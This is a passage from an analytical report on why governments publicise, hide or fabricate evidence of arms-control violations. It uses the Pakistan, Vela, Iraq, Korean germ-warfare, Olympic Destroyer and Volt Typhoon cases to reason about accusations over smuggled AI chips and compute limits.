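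Two intelligence reviews show that officials considered the general problem as well as individual cases. A 1975 CIA study recommended delaying "successive nuclear debuts" so that other countries would react to suspicions rather than certainties. A 1985 assessment argued that the longer nobody openly broke the rule, the harder it would become psychologically to break.

The perfect score on 13 cases deserves some caution, because the same two scholars coded both the predictions and the outcomes, and some codings are debatable. They count Pakistan's case as hidden, although Washington spent years asking other governments to block sales to its nuclear programme, which seems to count as sharing information under their own rules. They reject the idea that the US was simply shielding its friends, since neither India nor Iraq was an ally, but Washington leaned towards Iraq during its war with Iran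 in the 1980s. The documents on Israel are the strongest evidence, because they record officials explicitly stating the motive.

Hiding violations can also weaken a rule in the long run. If states know that the enforcer sometimes keeps quiet, they may suspect violations that never happened and arm against an innocent neighbour. The enforcer would like to promise to publish everything, but nobody would believe it, because it would be tempted to hide the next awkward violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, other countries discovered how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced while Washington was playing it down. Carnegie and Carson think this discovery was one reason states gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more power.

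### Pakistan's bomb in the 1980s

American officials kept quiet about Pakistan for a simpler reason: they needed it to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. The Symington amendment, a 1976 law, barred aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that started enriching uranium for weapons. In 1979 the Carter administration discovered Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and suspended aid. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. A few weeks later Defense Secretary Harold Brown told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the US would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*.

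In 1981 the Reagan administration obtained a waiver of the law and offered Pakistan a multi-billion-dollar aid package. Congress insisted that the aid stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. The following spring, American officials found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres, components of a nuclear device, abroad.

Reagan secretly sent General Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia, about its nuclear weapons work. In July 1982 Zia denied the allegations. The next day he accepted that the American information must be right, but would not put that in writing. Walters reported that Zia was either badly informed or a "superb and patriotic liar". Walters returned in October with drawings of the weapon designs, and Zia gave his word of honour that Pakistan would not develop a nuclear device. In November Secretary of State George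 Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances.

Washington had already shown Zia some of its best evidence, so the need to hide sources from Pakistan cannot fully explain its public silence. The administration was more worried about Congress. The Wilson Center's documents show that officials feared that if Pakistan told them the truth, they could not certify to Congress that Pakistan was not developing a weapon, and the aid would stop.

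In September 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia that enriching uranium above 5% would have the "same significance" as other forbidden steps. Uranium enriched to 5% can fuel power reactors but not bombs. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had wanted an explicit threat to cut off aid. The letter contained none (Burr, 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*), and Zia's reply in November did not mention the 5% limit.

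Congress tightened the law in 1985. Under the Pressler amendment, the president had to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. The Solarz amendment required the United States to cut off aid to any country that illegally bought American material for nuclear weapons. In June 1986 Adelman wrote that Zia had "lied to us again" and that Pakistan could now enrich uranium far enough for one or more devices. Reagan still certified that autumn that Pakistan did not possess one.

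In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel for enrichment machines. His main partner left the country just before agents could arrest him. A few weeks later Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that the State Department had alerted Pakistan to a problem that needed urgent attention, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Nobody has established how specific those alerts were. When Armacost said at the same meeting that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90%, which is weapons grade, Zia laughed it off.

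On 17 December a jury convicted Pervez. The same day, Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. This may have been literally true, because the law referred to possession and a country can have all the parts of a device without assembling them. In January 1988 Reagan invoked the Solarz amendment over the Pervez case and immediately waived it.

The US banned aid to Pakistan in 1990, soon after the Soviet army left Afghanistan, and Pakistan tested a bomb in 1998, according to the newspaper Dawn. Adelman thought a real threat to cut off aid would have made Zia stop enriching uranium. State Department analysts had concluded in 1981 that Pakistan would never give up the programme. Reagan did not make the threat, so it is not known which view was right.

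Carnegie and Carson call the Pakistani case "overdetermined", meaning that officials had several sufficient reasons to keep quiet, including fear of India's reaction. But Burr's documents include a 1984 CIA warning that Indian leaders already believed Pakistan had enough material for a bomb and that India might soon attack, so silence could do little to reassure India.

The laws that Congress passed to punish Pakistan also gave officials a reason not to find it guilty. Representative James Leach said in 1987 that the Solarz amendment put the administration so much "on the spot" that a waiver was almost inevitable.

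### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979, Vela 6911, an American satellite built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two flashes because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, acting alone or together.

Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, describe how much the Carter administration had to lose from a firm answer about the event's cause. President Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and proof of an Israeli test would have brought demands for sanctions on Israel. Britain worried that a leak would disturb its talks on the future of Rhodesia.

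The first assessments pointed to a nuclear test. Three scientists convened by the CIA reported in October 1979 that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion, and one of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, put the odds at two to one in favor. Cohen and Burr report in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that the CIA put the probability at 90% or more. But the Vela satellite was more than two years past its design life, and its two light sensors disagreed about the second flash. Aircraft searched for fallout and found none. Scientists in New Zealand reported radioactive rainwater, then withdrew the finding.

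Meanwhile, State Department officials planned for a possible leak. A paper of 10 October included the option of continuing nuclear negotiations with South Africa as if nothing had happened. Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, wanted to tell Congress, allies and South Africa before the press found out. The story leaked on 25 October, before the administration had told them. The State Department then confirmed only that it was investigating a possible "low yield nuclear explosion".

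The White House science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina of MIT to investigate, and limited them to technical questions. In January 1980 they reported that they could not tell whether there had been an explosion. Washington used this finding to restart its nuclear talks with South Africa. By May the panel had concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear and might have been sunlight reflecting off a small meteoroid or a piece of debris near the satellite.

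Carter was not persuaded. On 27 February he wrote in his diary of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb at sea. In June Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a whitewash. He cited underwater sound recordings that the Naval Research Laboratory had traced to waters near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. The government never agreed on a public statement.

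Cohen and Burr brought former officials together in 2019 to compare memories. Richard Muller, who had served on the panel, said people who knew its members would find the idea of political pressure laughable. John Despres, who had been the CIA's national intelligence officer for proliferation, thought no pressure was needed, because the government required much stronger proof before acting than the intelligence could provide, which was "generally convenient, both politically and diplomatically". John Deutch, then at the Energy Department, still believed there had been no test. Cohen and Burr believe there was one. Much of the record remains secret.

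In Pakistan's case, officials knew about the violation and kept quiet. After the Vela flash, the administration could avoid making an accusation, without lying, by never reaching a conclusion. Officials could do the same even more easily with AI compute, because a suspicious building in a satellite image could always be an ordinary cloud data center. A government that wants to avoid a dispute can keep asking for more evidence.

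### Reasons for silence over compute

The three-state model fits smuggling fairly well if the third party is a reseller rather than a state. If a government announces that China has obtained huge numbers of banned chips, a hesitant middleman in Malaysia learns that many others have got away with smuggling. The model fits a two-party limit on compute less well, because there might be no uninformed third state to protect. If Washington caught Beijing cheating, the United States would be the country most likely to cheat in response.

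A government can also keep a violation secret only if others can't discover it. Private analysts found traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of Chinese models and signs of smuggling in customs data, so a government could not have kept those violations quiet for long. It has more choice about whether to disclose small clusters and unreleased models, because it may be the only outsider that knows about them.

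A government may also stay silent to protect a bargain. In the blame game, any further harm that an accusation does to the accuser, d, raises the threshold for accusing. If an accusation has a 40% chance of wrecking a trade truce worth 20, d is 8 and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.5 to 1. The government then stays silent even if it is certain that exposure would hurt its rival.

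Washington and Beijing had such a truce in 2026. Stanciuc reported in September that their tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth export controls were due to end on 10 November. Washington still accused Moonshot in July and published the distillation advisory in September. But it aimed its accusations mainly at companies, and in the advisory it claimed only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. Perhaps this wording helped to protect the talks, although the agencies may simply have had no stronger evidence.

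The best-documented case of restraint is Washington's June decision to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese firms. Washington withheld a penalty rather than an accusation, since an official had already accused DeepSeek in February. The 2015 theft of American personnel files, for which Washington never formally blamed China, is closer to a withheld accusation. There may well be similar cases involving chips that no one outside government knows about. Many of the documents on Pakistan and the Vela flash took 25 to 37 years to become public.

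Keeping a secret for a rival also gives both sides leverage. Walters could warn Zia that American aid was at risk if Congress learned what Pakistan was buying. A violator can threaten to reveal that the enforcer knew all along, as Carnegie and Carson note. After Carter stopped pressing Israel about its past nuclear dealings with South Africa, Gerard Smith warned in 1977 that America's enemies could accuse it of "indirect complicity" if those dealings became public.

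Some officials may keep quiet because disclosure would bring demands for action that they could not meet. The US cannot remove chips from a data center in Inner Mongolia, and an official who announced a large cluster there would have to explain what happens next. Carnegie and Carson found little sign of this fear in the nuclear files, and Washington did publicise the Argentine and Brazilian programmes although it expected to fail to stop them. Judging by the case of Pakistan, the fear seems to grow when a law requires the government to act. Export rules give American officials more discretion about whom to blacklist, so they have less need to avoid the facts.

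### Vague accusations

A government can make a vague statement as a middle course between accusing and keeping silent. The newspaper stories about South Korea in the 1970s cited "high-ranking Administration officials". The stories put pressure on Seoul and warned its suppliers without Washington having to criticise an ally officially. South Korea could then back down without admitting anything.

A vague accusation should also lead fewer others to copy a violation than proof would. The CIA reasoned in 1975 that other countries respond more slowly to a suspicion than to a demonstrated fact. An unnamed official's claim that DeepSeek has Blackwell chips does not oblige China to reply or the Commerce Department to act, and it leaves DeepSeek's rivals unsure whether smuggling works.

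Careful wording can serve the same purpose in an official finding. Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, without addressing its uranium enrichment. A finding that a company has "access to" banned chips would be similarly convenient, because it covers smuggling, lawful rental and much in between.

### When the accused gains from doubt

Some accused states prefer to leave their rivals guessing rather than clear their names. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power facing a small state that may have built advanced weapons. The small state can let in inspectors who never make mistakes, or refuse. The big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that would attack an unarmed state but might hold back from an armed one.

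A sensible small state may hide weapons that would otherwise protect it, because a big power that learns of them may decide the state is reckless enough to share them with terrorists, and attack. A state with no weapons can look just the same. This differs from the disclosure models, in which a state with strong evidence shows it and the audience assumes the worst of any state that doesn't.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the big power is a dove, 20% that it is a hawk and 50% that it is an opportunist. An attack lowers the small state's payoff by 10, or by 6 if the small state has weapons. Building weapons lowers its payoff by 2 and always succeeds, and the chance that the state is reckless is tiny.

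With inspections, an unarmed state faces a 70% chance of attack and an expected loss of 7. If it arms, only hawks remain a threat and its expected loss falls to 1.2. The state builds weapons because they reduce its expected loss by 5.8.

Without inspections, the big power cannot see the weapons, so building them does not make an attack less likely. Their only benefit is to reduce the small state's loss by 4 if it is attacked. When the chance of attack is 50%, the expected benefit is 2, which equals the loss from building them, so the state is indifferent between building and not building. If the opportunists' gains from attacking are spread evenly, the state builds 40% of the time, which creates just enough doubt to deter two-fifths of the opportunists.

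The big power benefits, because it faces an armed rival 40% of the time instead of always. But the chance of war rises from 20% to 50%, and the small state's expected loss rises from 3.2 to 5. With other numbers, both sides benefit from the doubt. Only opportunists want inspections, since hawks and doves have already decided what to do.

Iraq is Baliga and Sjöström's main example. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s. When he told his inner circle that none were left, somebody suggested removing all doubt, and he refused because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. The doubt may have helped him against some of them, but it did not deter the United States, which invaded in 2003 after presenting evidence that proved false. American officials said they feared that Iraq would pass weapons to terrorists, as the model's reckless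 type would. Hinting at weapons makes a rival who believes this more likely to attack.

### Would a state want rivals to overestimate its compute?

A state might hope that rivals who overestimate its AI compute will be less likely to race it and more cautious about attacking its networks. An inflated estimate could also attract customers and investors. But chips protect a state much less directly than nuclear weapons do. The state must first use them to train and run useful models, which gives a frightened rival months to tighten export controls, buy more chips or sabotage the data center.

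China has reason to want Washington to overestimate China's domestic chip production, which would make export controls look futile, and to underestimate the number of smuggled chips, which would make stricter enforcement look unnecessary. DeepSeek's failure to disclose its training hardware, while some newspapers reported that it was using Huawei chips, suited both aims. DeepSeek may also have kept quiet simply because admitting that it used Nvidia's Blackwell chips would have brought trouble.

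Under an agreed limit on compute, a state with far fewer chips than the limit allows might refuse inspections to hide its weakness. Other states would probably take the refusal as a sign of hidden chips, just as they took Iraq's resistance to inspections as a sign of hidden weapons. Inspections could also lead such a state to buy more chips, so that it reaches the limit before inspectors can expose its weakness. *Transparency and Strategic Stability* (Acton 2012) describes the same risk for nuclear forces, where greater openness could set off an arms build-up.

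## Exaggerated and fabricated evidence

Before the 2003 war, the United States accused Iraq of hiding weapons, partly on the basis of forged letters and a story an informant had made up. Nobody has shown that American officials forged anything themselves. A false accusation over AI compute could likewise come from a government that is lying, careless or deceived.

### Ways for evidence to mislead

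Suppose a government announces that a rival's leading AI company is training models on 5,000 smuggled Blackwells, and the claim is false. Any of these could have happened:

| What went wrong | How it could happen here | Does the accusing government believe the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Analysts mistake a cryptocurrency mine for the company's data center | Yes |
| Selective use of true facts | Officials publish a genuine invoice and leave out the contract showing that the company lawfully rents the chips abroad | Perhaps not |
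| Overstated confidence | Analysts put the chance at 60%, and a minister says "we know" | Partly |
| Forgery | An official, or an informant who wants money, invents an invoice | Not if officials forged it |
| False flag | A competitor plants records so that investigators blame the wrong company | Yes |

An accuser can withdraw an honest error once somebody explains it, though embarrassment may delay this. In the 1980s the United States accused Soviet allies of using a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia, which was probably an error of this kind. Selective evidence is harder to catch because every document is real. Tests for forgery find nothing, and somebody has to think to ask for the missing papers. Overstated confidence usually comes out only if an inquiry reads the analysts' original reports.

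### When a forgery pays

A simple condition illustrates when a government would be tempted to forge. Say a forgery gains the accuser G if the audience believes it and costs R in lost credibility if somebody exposes it. Let d be the chance of exposure (in the blame game, d meant something else, the extra harm from accusing). The forger expects

(1 − d)G − dR,

which is above zero only when d is less than G / (G + R). If G is 3 and R is 9, the forgery pays when the chance of exposure is below 3/12, or 25%.

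A government can lower d by saying that its evidence is too secret to show, or by making claims about a site that no outsider can enter. A friendly audience lowers both d and R, because it doesn't look hard for mistakes and may forgive those that others find. R also matters less to a leader who expects to leave office before the truth emerges. If that leader gives the loss a third of its full weight, R falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold rises to 50%.

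The condition assumes that exposure cancels the gain, but a government may start a war or tighten an export rule before anyone has examined the documents. A forger that keeps G whatever happens has an expected payoff of G − dR, so the threshold rises to G/R, or 33%. The condition also covers only one forgery. If a government forges five documents and each has an independent 10% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 41%.

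It also compares forging only with doing nothing, but the government could instead make the same claim without showing proof. Suppose an unsupported claim gains 1.5 if it isn't exposed and has a 5% chance of exposure, while a forged document gains 3 if it isn't exposed and has a 20% chance. With R at 9, the unsupported claim is worth about 0.98 and the forgery 0.6. A government that can plausibly cite secret sources therefore seldom needs to forge evidence.

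Some forgers support a claim that is true, perhaps to avoid revealing the real source. Such a forgery is harder to expose because investigators' other evidence agrees with it, but exposing it may discredit a correct accusation. The forger may also be an informant or a seller of documents rather than the government. Such people have little credibility to lose, and the government that trusts them suffers most of the damage if the forgery is exposed.

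### Germ warfare in Korea, 1952

On 22 February 1952, during the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister claimed that American planes were dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, soon alleged that 448 American aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects over north-east China in less than a week. For a month that spring, the charges took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage, according to *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016).

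The accusers turned down repeated offers from the World Health Organization and the Red Cross to investigate on site, and instead invited groups that answered to Moscow. The best known was a commission led by Joseph Needham, an eminent British scientist, which published a 669-page report. Its members did no field work of their own, as Needham told the press. The only bacteriologist among them was a Soviet microbiologist who was also a KGB general. He had worked on the Soviet trial of Japan's wartime germ warfare scientists, and the commission alleged that the Americans were using devices much like Japan's.

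Scientists abroad objected that some of the insects do not naturally carry the diseases in question and would have frozen within moments in a Korean winter. The United States made no biological weapons for use against people until the end of 1954. It did have wheat rust, a crop disease, but neither China nor North Korea ever accused it of using this.

The best evidence of fraud came from the accusers' side. In May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership wrote to Mao that "the accusations against the Americans were fictitious" and promised to punish Soviet personnel who had helped to fabricate the proof. The letter and related documents became public in 1998. They were products of a power struggle in which Lavrenty Beria was using the affair against Nikita Khrushchev's protégés, so Beria had a motive to make it look bad. But a Chinese source agrees that the accusations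 were false.

Wu Zhili ran the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea. In a memoir that a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death, he called the affair a false alarm. Soldiers had reported insects in the snow in January 1952, but his laboratory found no dangerous germs on the insects and he found no suspicious deaths. When he told the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, Peng accused him of speaking for the enemy. Wu kept his job and helped prepare for the visiting commissions. He had to persuade a reluctant lieutenant to lie to the Needham commission about where the lieutenant had found fleas.

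If Wu is right, the campaign may have begun as an honest mistake and become a fabrication when leaders continued it after their own doctors had found nothing. Leitenberg considers it deliberate fraud and describes Soviet and Chinese claims about American germ warfare going back to 1949. China and North Korea still maintain the charges.

Closing the sites and choosing the investigators kept d, the chance of exposure, very low. Documentary proof became public 46 years later, after Stalin, Mao and Zhou had died.

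### The Niger papers and Curveball

In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President Bush, citing the British government, said that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The next month Washington gave the International Atomic Energy Agency documents about a sale of uranium by Niger. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. VOA, the US broadcaster, reported that his staff had compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government.

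The letters were poorly forged. CNN (2003) cited sources who called the signature of Niger's president on one letter "childlike". Another letter, dated October 2000, was on the stationery of a 1980s military government and carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office 14 years earlier.

Four days after ElBaradei spoke, the CIA accepted his conclusion in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003). The paper adds that a foreign government had supplied the documents, and that Washington had expressed doubts about them when it handed them over. American officials therefore appear to have passed on forged documents they already doubted. The British government maintained that its own claim rested on other intelligence, which the forged documents could not disprove.

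Inspectors took at most about a month to show that the papers were forged, because they had genuine letters to compare them with. The exposure made little difference to the decision to invade. The invasion began 13 days after ElBaradei's statement.

An Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American agencies relied mainly on him when they told policymakers in October 2002 that Iraq had such laboratories, and Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council drawings of them in February 2003. Aftergood (2006), in *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*, reported that apparently no one ever made more than drawings. An official inquiry had stated that analysts had replicated the laboratories, but Milton Leitenberg found no sign of a working copy.

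Some CIA officers had doubted Curveball before Powell spoke. One recalled warning the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator. Another described warning the director, George Tenet, by telephone around midnight before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet did not remember the warnings, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'". After the invasion, a CIA analyst in Iraq reported serious doubts about Curveball's story. Late in 2003 the agency was still reluctant to admit that he had lied, partly because of how the admission would look to CIA leadership and the White House, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

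A presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" their pre-war judgments on Iraq's suspected weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. It found no evidence that political pressure had shaped the intelligence, but Bush had not authorised it to examine how policymakers used that intelligence. On this account, an informant lied, the agencies erred, and officials presented the intelligence too confidently, which still damages American credibility.

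### Planted clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, a destructive program disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, around the time of the opening ceremony. Researchers soon noticed that it resembled the work of Chinese groups and of Lazarus, a North Korean group.

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found what looked like a decisive clue. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record called the Rich header to many of the programs they build. It lists the tools and versions the programmer used. The Olympic program's header was identical to one from a Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same system.

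Kaspersky then found that the header did not match the program. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from 1998, but the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when that tool came out. The program also began with code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. The attackers had copied the header from a Lazarus program. Kaspersky also found a later copy of the wiping program with what seemed to be a genuine header. If its timestamp is right, somebody built it less than two hours after the attack, perhaps too hurriedly to add the fake header.

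Analysts could prove that the clue was false without learning who had planted it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, published in March 2018, left that question open, although the attackers had used some of the same internet services as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. That overlap was also weak evidence, because attackers can easily imitate another group's choice of hosting company.

In October 2020 the British government said that a cyber unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had tried to disguise itself as North Korean and Chinese hackers in a cyberattack (The Independent, 2020). The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment covering the attack. The indictment alleges that the attackers made the code look like the work of the North Korean group Lazarus, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. No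 court has tried the charges.

Kaspersky's analysts held back at first because the match with Lazarus seemed too good to be true. A government under public pressure to name a culprit might not have waited.

### Laboratories in Ukraine

For years, Russia had accused the United States of running suspicious biological laboratories near its borders. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed that American-funded work there broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes Russia's case, which was based on documents supposedly recovered from captured Ukrainian laboratories.

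At a formal meeting of the convention's members that September, Russia said that a US patent could have uses in biological warfare, that Ukrainian laboratories held germs with little relevance to local diseases, and that a Turkish-made drone could carry equipment able to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. It also objected to money from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. The United States and Ukraine answered each point. With eight other countries, they had already issued a statement praising the programme's contribution to public health. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

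The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) ended without a consensus on the outcome. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, counted 90 states at the meeting. Only Russia alleged a breach. Eight others thought its questions deserved answers, and 42 rejected the allegations.

Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained (United Nations, 2022). Russia's envoy said Western countries were afraid of an investigation (United Nations, *UN / Ukraine Biological Weapons*, 2022). That argument has some force, since a government that refuses an investigation may have something to hide, as China and North Korea did in 1952. But the proposed commission would have been made up of the Council's own members, including Russia, with four weeks to report, and the Russian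 draft did not explain how the commission would work.

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released files on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. *Ukraine’s Biolabs* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented this as proof that Russia had been right. The American magazine Reason was unimpressed in *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026), and Raymond (2026) accused Gabbard of spreading falsehoods in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*.

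Washington had openly defended the funding in 2022, so the release confirmed something that nobody disputed. Russia still has not shown that anyone in the laboratories was making weapons. Its complaint looks like a selective use of facts, although outsiders can't rule out that some Russian officials believed it. A government could make a similar complaint about compute by starting from a genuine list of foreign-funded data centers and asserting without evidence that they served a banned military project.

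### China's case that Volt Typhoon was an invention

In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into critical infrastructure in the United States. In February 2024 the US agency CISA warned that the group was preparing for destructive attacks in case of a major crisis.

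China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) replied that April in *Volt Typhoon* (2024), arguing that the agencies had published technical traces without explaining how they had tied them to the Chinese state. It searched a public database for 29 program samples from the agencies' reports and found 13, which had links to five internet addresses. ThreatMon, a US-based security company, had once listed those addresses in a report on Dark Power, a criminal ransomware gang. A later version of ThreatMon's report no longer showed the list, but the Chinese analysts found it underneath the picture on the back cover. They concluded that Volt Typhoon was probably a criminal gang and that American agencies were exaggerating the threat to win bigger budgets.

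ThreatMon's chief technology officer denied any American pressure. He said the company had removed the addresses because later analysis suggested they might be wrong, and that its research did not support a connection between the groups, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. Trellix, which the Chinese analysts also cited, rejected their conclusion too. Unrelated programs can contact the same address, so five shared addresses are weak evidence. Both companies sell security services to Western customers, which gives them an interest in the dispute, but they also know their own data best.

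A third Chinese report, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), described Marble, an American toolkit that disguises the origin of malicious code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble is a fair reason to distrust foreign words in a program, but it is poor evidence about Volt Typhoon, which mostly used tools already on its victims' computers and so left little code of its own to disguise. In *China's Influence Ops*, SentinelOne thought the report was meant to stir up American debate over Section 702, a surveillance law, and to support the removal of foreign technology from Chinese government systems.

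The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed people, that at a secret meeting in December 2024 Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took this as a tacit admission, but Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a passage describing the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* presented them as a confirmation, a small overstatement.

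In April 2026 CISA and partner agencies in Britain, Germany, Japan and elsewhere still attributed the group to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). They are probably right, because China's alternative explanation depends on research that the researchers themselves say does not support it. But China reasonably objected that the agencies had asked the public to take the link to Beijing largely on trust.

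### Forging evidence of illicit compute

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly proven that a government fabricated evidence about AI compute. The weakest official claims are China's allegation, made without test results, that the H20 has a backdoor, and the American distillation advisory, which contains impossible dates. Either could be an honest mistake or an exaggeration. The best-documented allegations of fakery are against smugglers, whom American prosecutors accuse of using dummy servers and false paperwork. But governments have published few documents that anyone could test, so a fabrication might well have gone unnoticed.

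| Evidence | How somebody could falsify it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and shipping papers | Invent a buyer, quantity or serial number | The chipmaker, the bank or a customs office, from its own records |
| Satellite images | Alter a picture, or give the wrong place or date | Anyone who buys another company's image of the same spot |
| Photographs inside a data center | Generate them, or stage them elsewhere | A visitor to the site |
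| Server logs | Edit the text, or send traffic through accounts that appear to belong to the accused | Cloud and payment companies with separate copies |
| Traces in a model's weights | Imitate another chip's pattern before training | Anyone who repeats the test can confirm the pattern, but not that it is honest |

An accuser would find it hard to forge traces in a model that the developer has already released, because thousands of people may hold copies and a doctored version would not match theirs. The developer could forge traces much more easily. It could presumably calculate a permitted chip's pattern, as DePue did for Blackwells, and start training from that. The pattern could then point to the wrong source, like the header in the Olympic program.

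AI tools make it easy to produce convincing images and documents. They should help forgers avoid the kind of blunder that exposed the Niger letters, such as an outdated letterhead, but they can't change the records that banks and chipmakers hold. Suppose an examiner has a 40% chance of spotting a forged invoice by its appearance, and a separate search of sales records has a 20% chance of exposing it. Together they catch it 52% of the time. If AI cuts the first chance to 5%, the total falls to 24%, just below the 25% threshold under which forging is worthwhile. If the records search had a 60% chance of exposing the forgery, the total would still be 62%.

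Examiners can also use AI, for example to compare a suspicious invoice with thousands of genuine ones, and it is hard to predict whether forgers or examiners will gain more. When documents are easy to forge, a company that did buy smuggled chips can dismiss a genuine invoice as AI-made. Honest accusers would then persuade fewer people by publishing documents, unless records from another source backed them up.

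Nvidia could run this kind of check on the serial number in the Shanghai loan papers. The check could immediately expose a made-up number, but a number copied from a real machine would pass, and an investigator would then have to find the machine.

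## How far to believe an accusation or a silence

Outsiders usually have to judge an accusation before anyone has checked the evidence, and sometimes nobody ever checks it. They can still ask how the accuser would behave if the claim were true and how it would behave if it were false. They can then use Bayes' rule to revise their estimate of the probability that the claim is true, based on those two guesses.

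Suppose there are 1,000 occasions on which a government might suspect a rival of hiding a cluster of AI chips, and the rival has one on 100 of them. The government makes an accusation 60% of the time when the cluster exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't, either by mistake or to hurt the rival. That makes 60 true accusations and 180 false ones, so an accusation is 25% likely to be true. The government stays silent on the other 760 occasions, and the cluster exists on 40 of those, so silence lowers the probability of a hidden cluster from 10% to about 5%.

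Statisticians call the original 10% the prior and the revised figure the posterior. The posterior is quicker to calculate with odds. The accuser is three times as likely to make an accusation if the cluster exists as if it doesn't, so an accusation triples the odds that it exists, from 1:9 to 3:9, which is again 25%.

The same prior of 10% gives very different results with other accusers:

| Accuser | Accuses if the cluster exists | Accuses if it doesn't | Probability after an accusation | Probability after silence |
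|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Always accuses | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never silent |
| Accuses very readily | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Usually protects its sources | 10% | 2% | 36% | 9% |
| Loses by accusing | 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |

An accusation from a government that always accuses does not change the probability of guilt. If a government accuses very readily but not always, its accusations are weak evidence, but its silence is more informative. For example, if Washington criticised every large Chinese AI company except one, that would be some evidence in that company's favour.

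Silence from a government that usually protects its sources means almost nothing. Before the 1960 election, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs showing otherwise, but he kept them secret and the public went on worrying, as Good Authority recounts, so anyone who took his silence as confirmation was wrong.

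### Talk that nobody can check

The table takes the accuser's habits as given. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a self-interested speaker would say when lying carries no direct penalty and the listener cannot check. They found that the listener can believe the speaker only about the broad range in which the truth lies, and that this range widens as the two sides' interests diverge.

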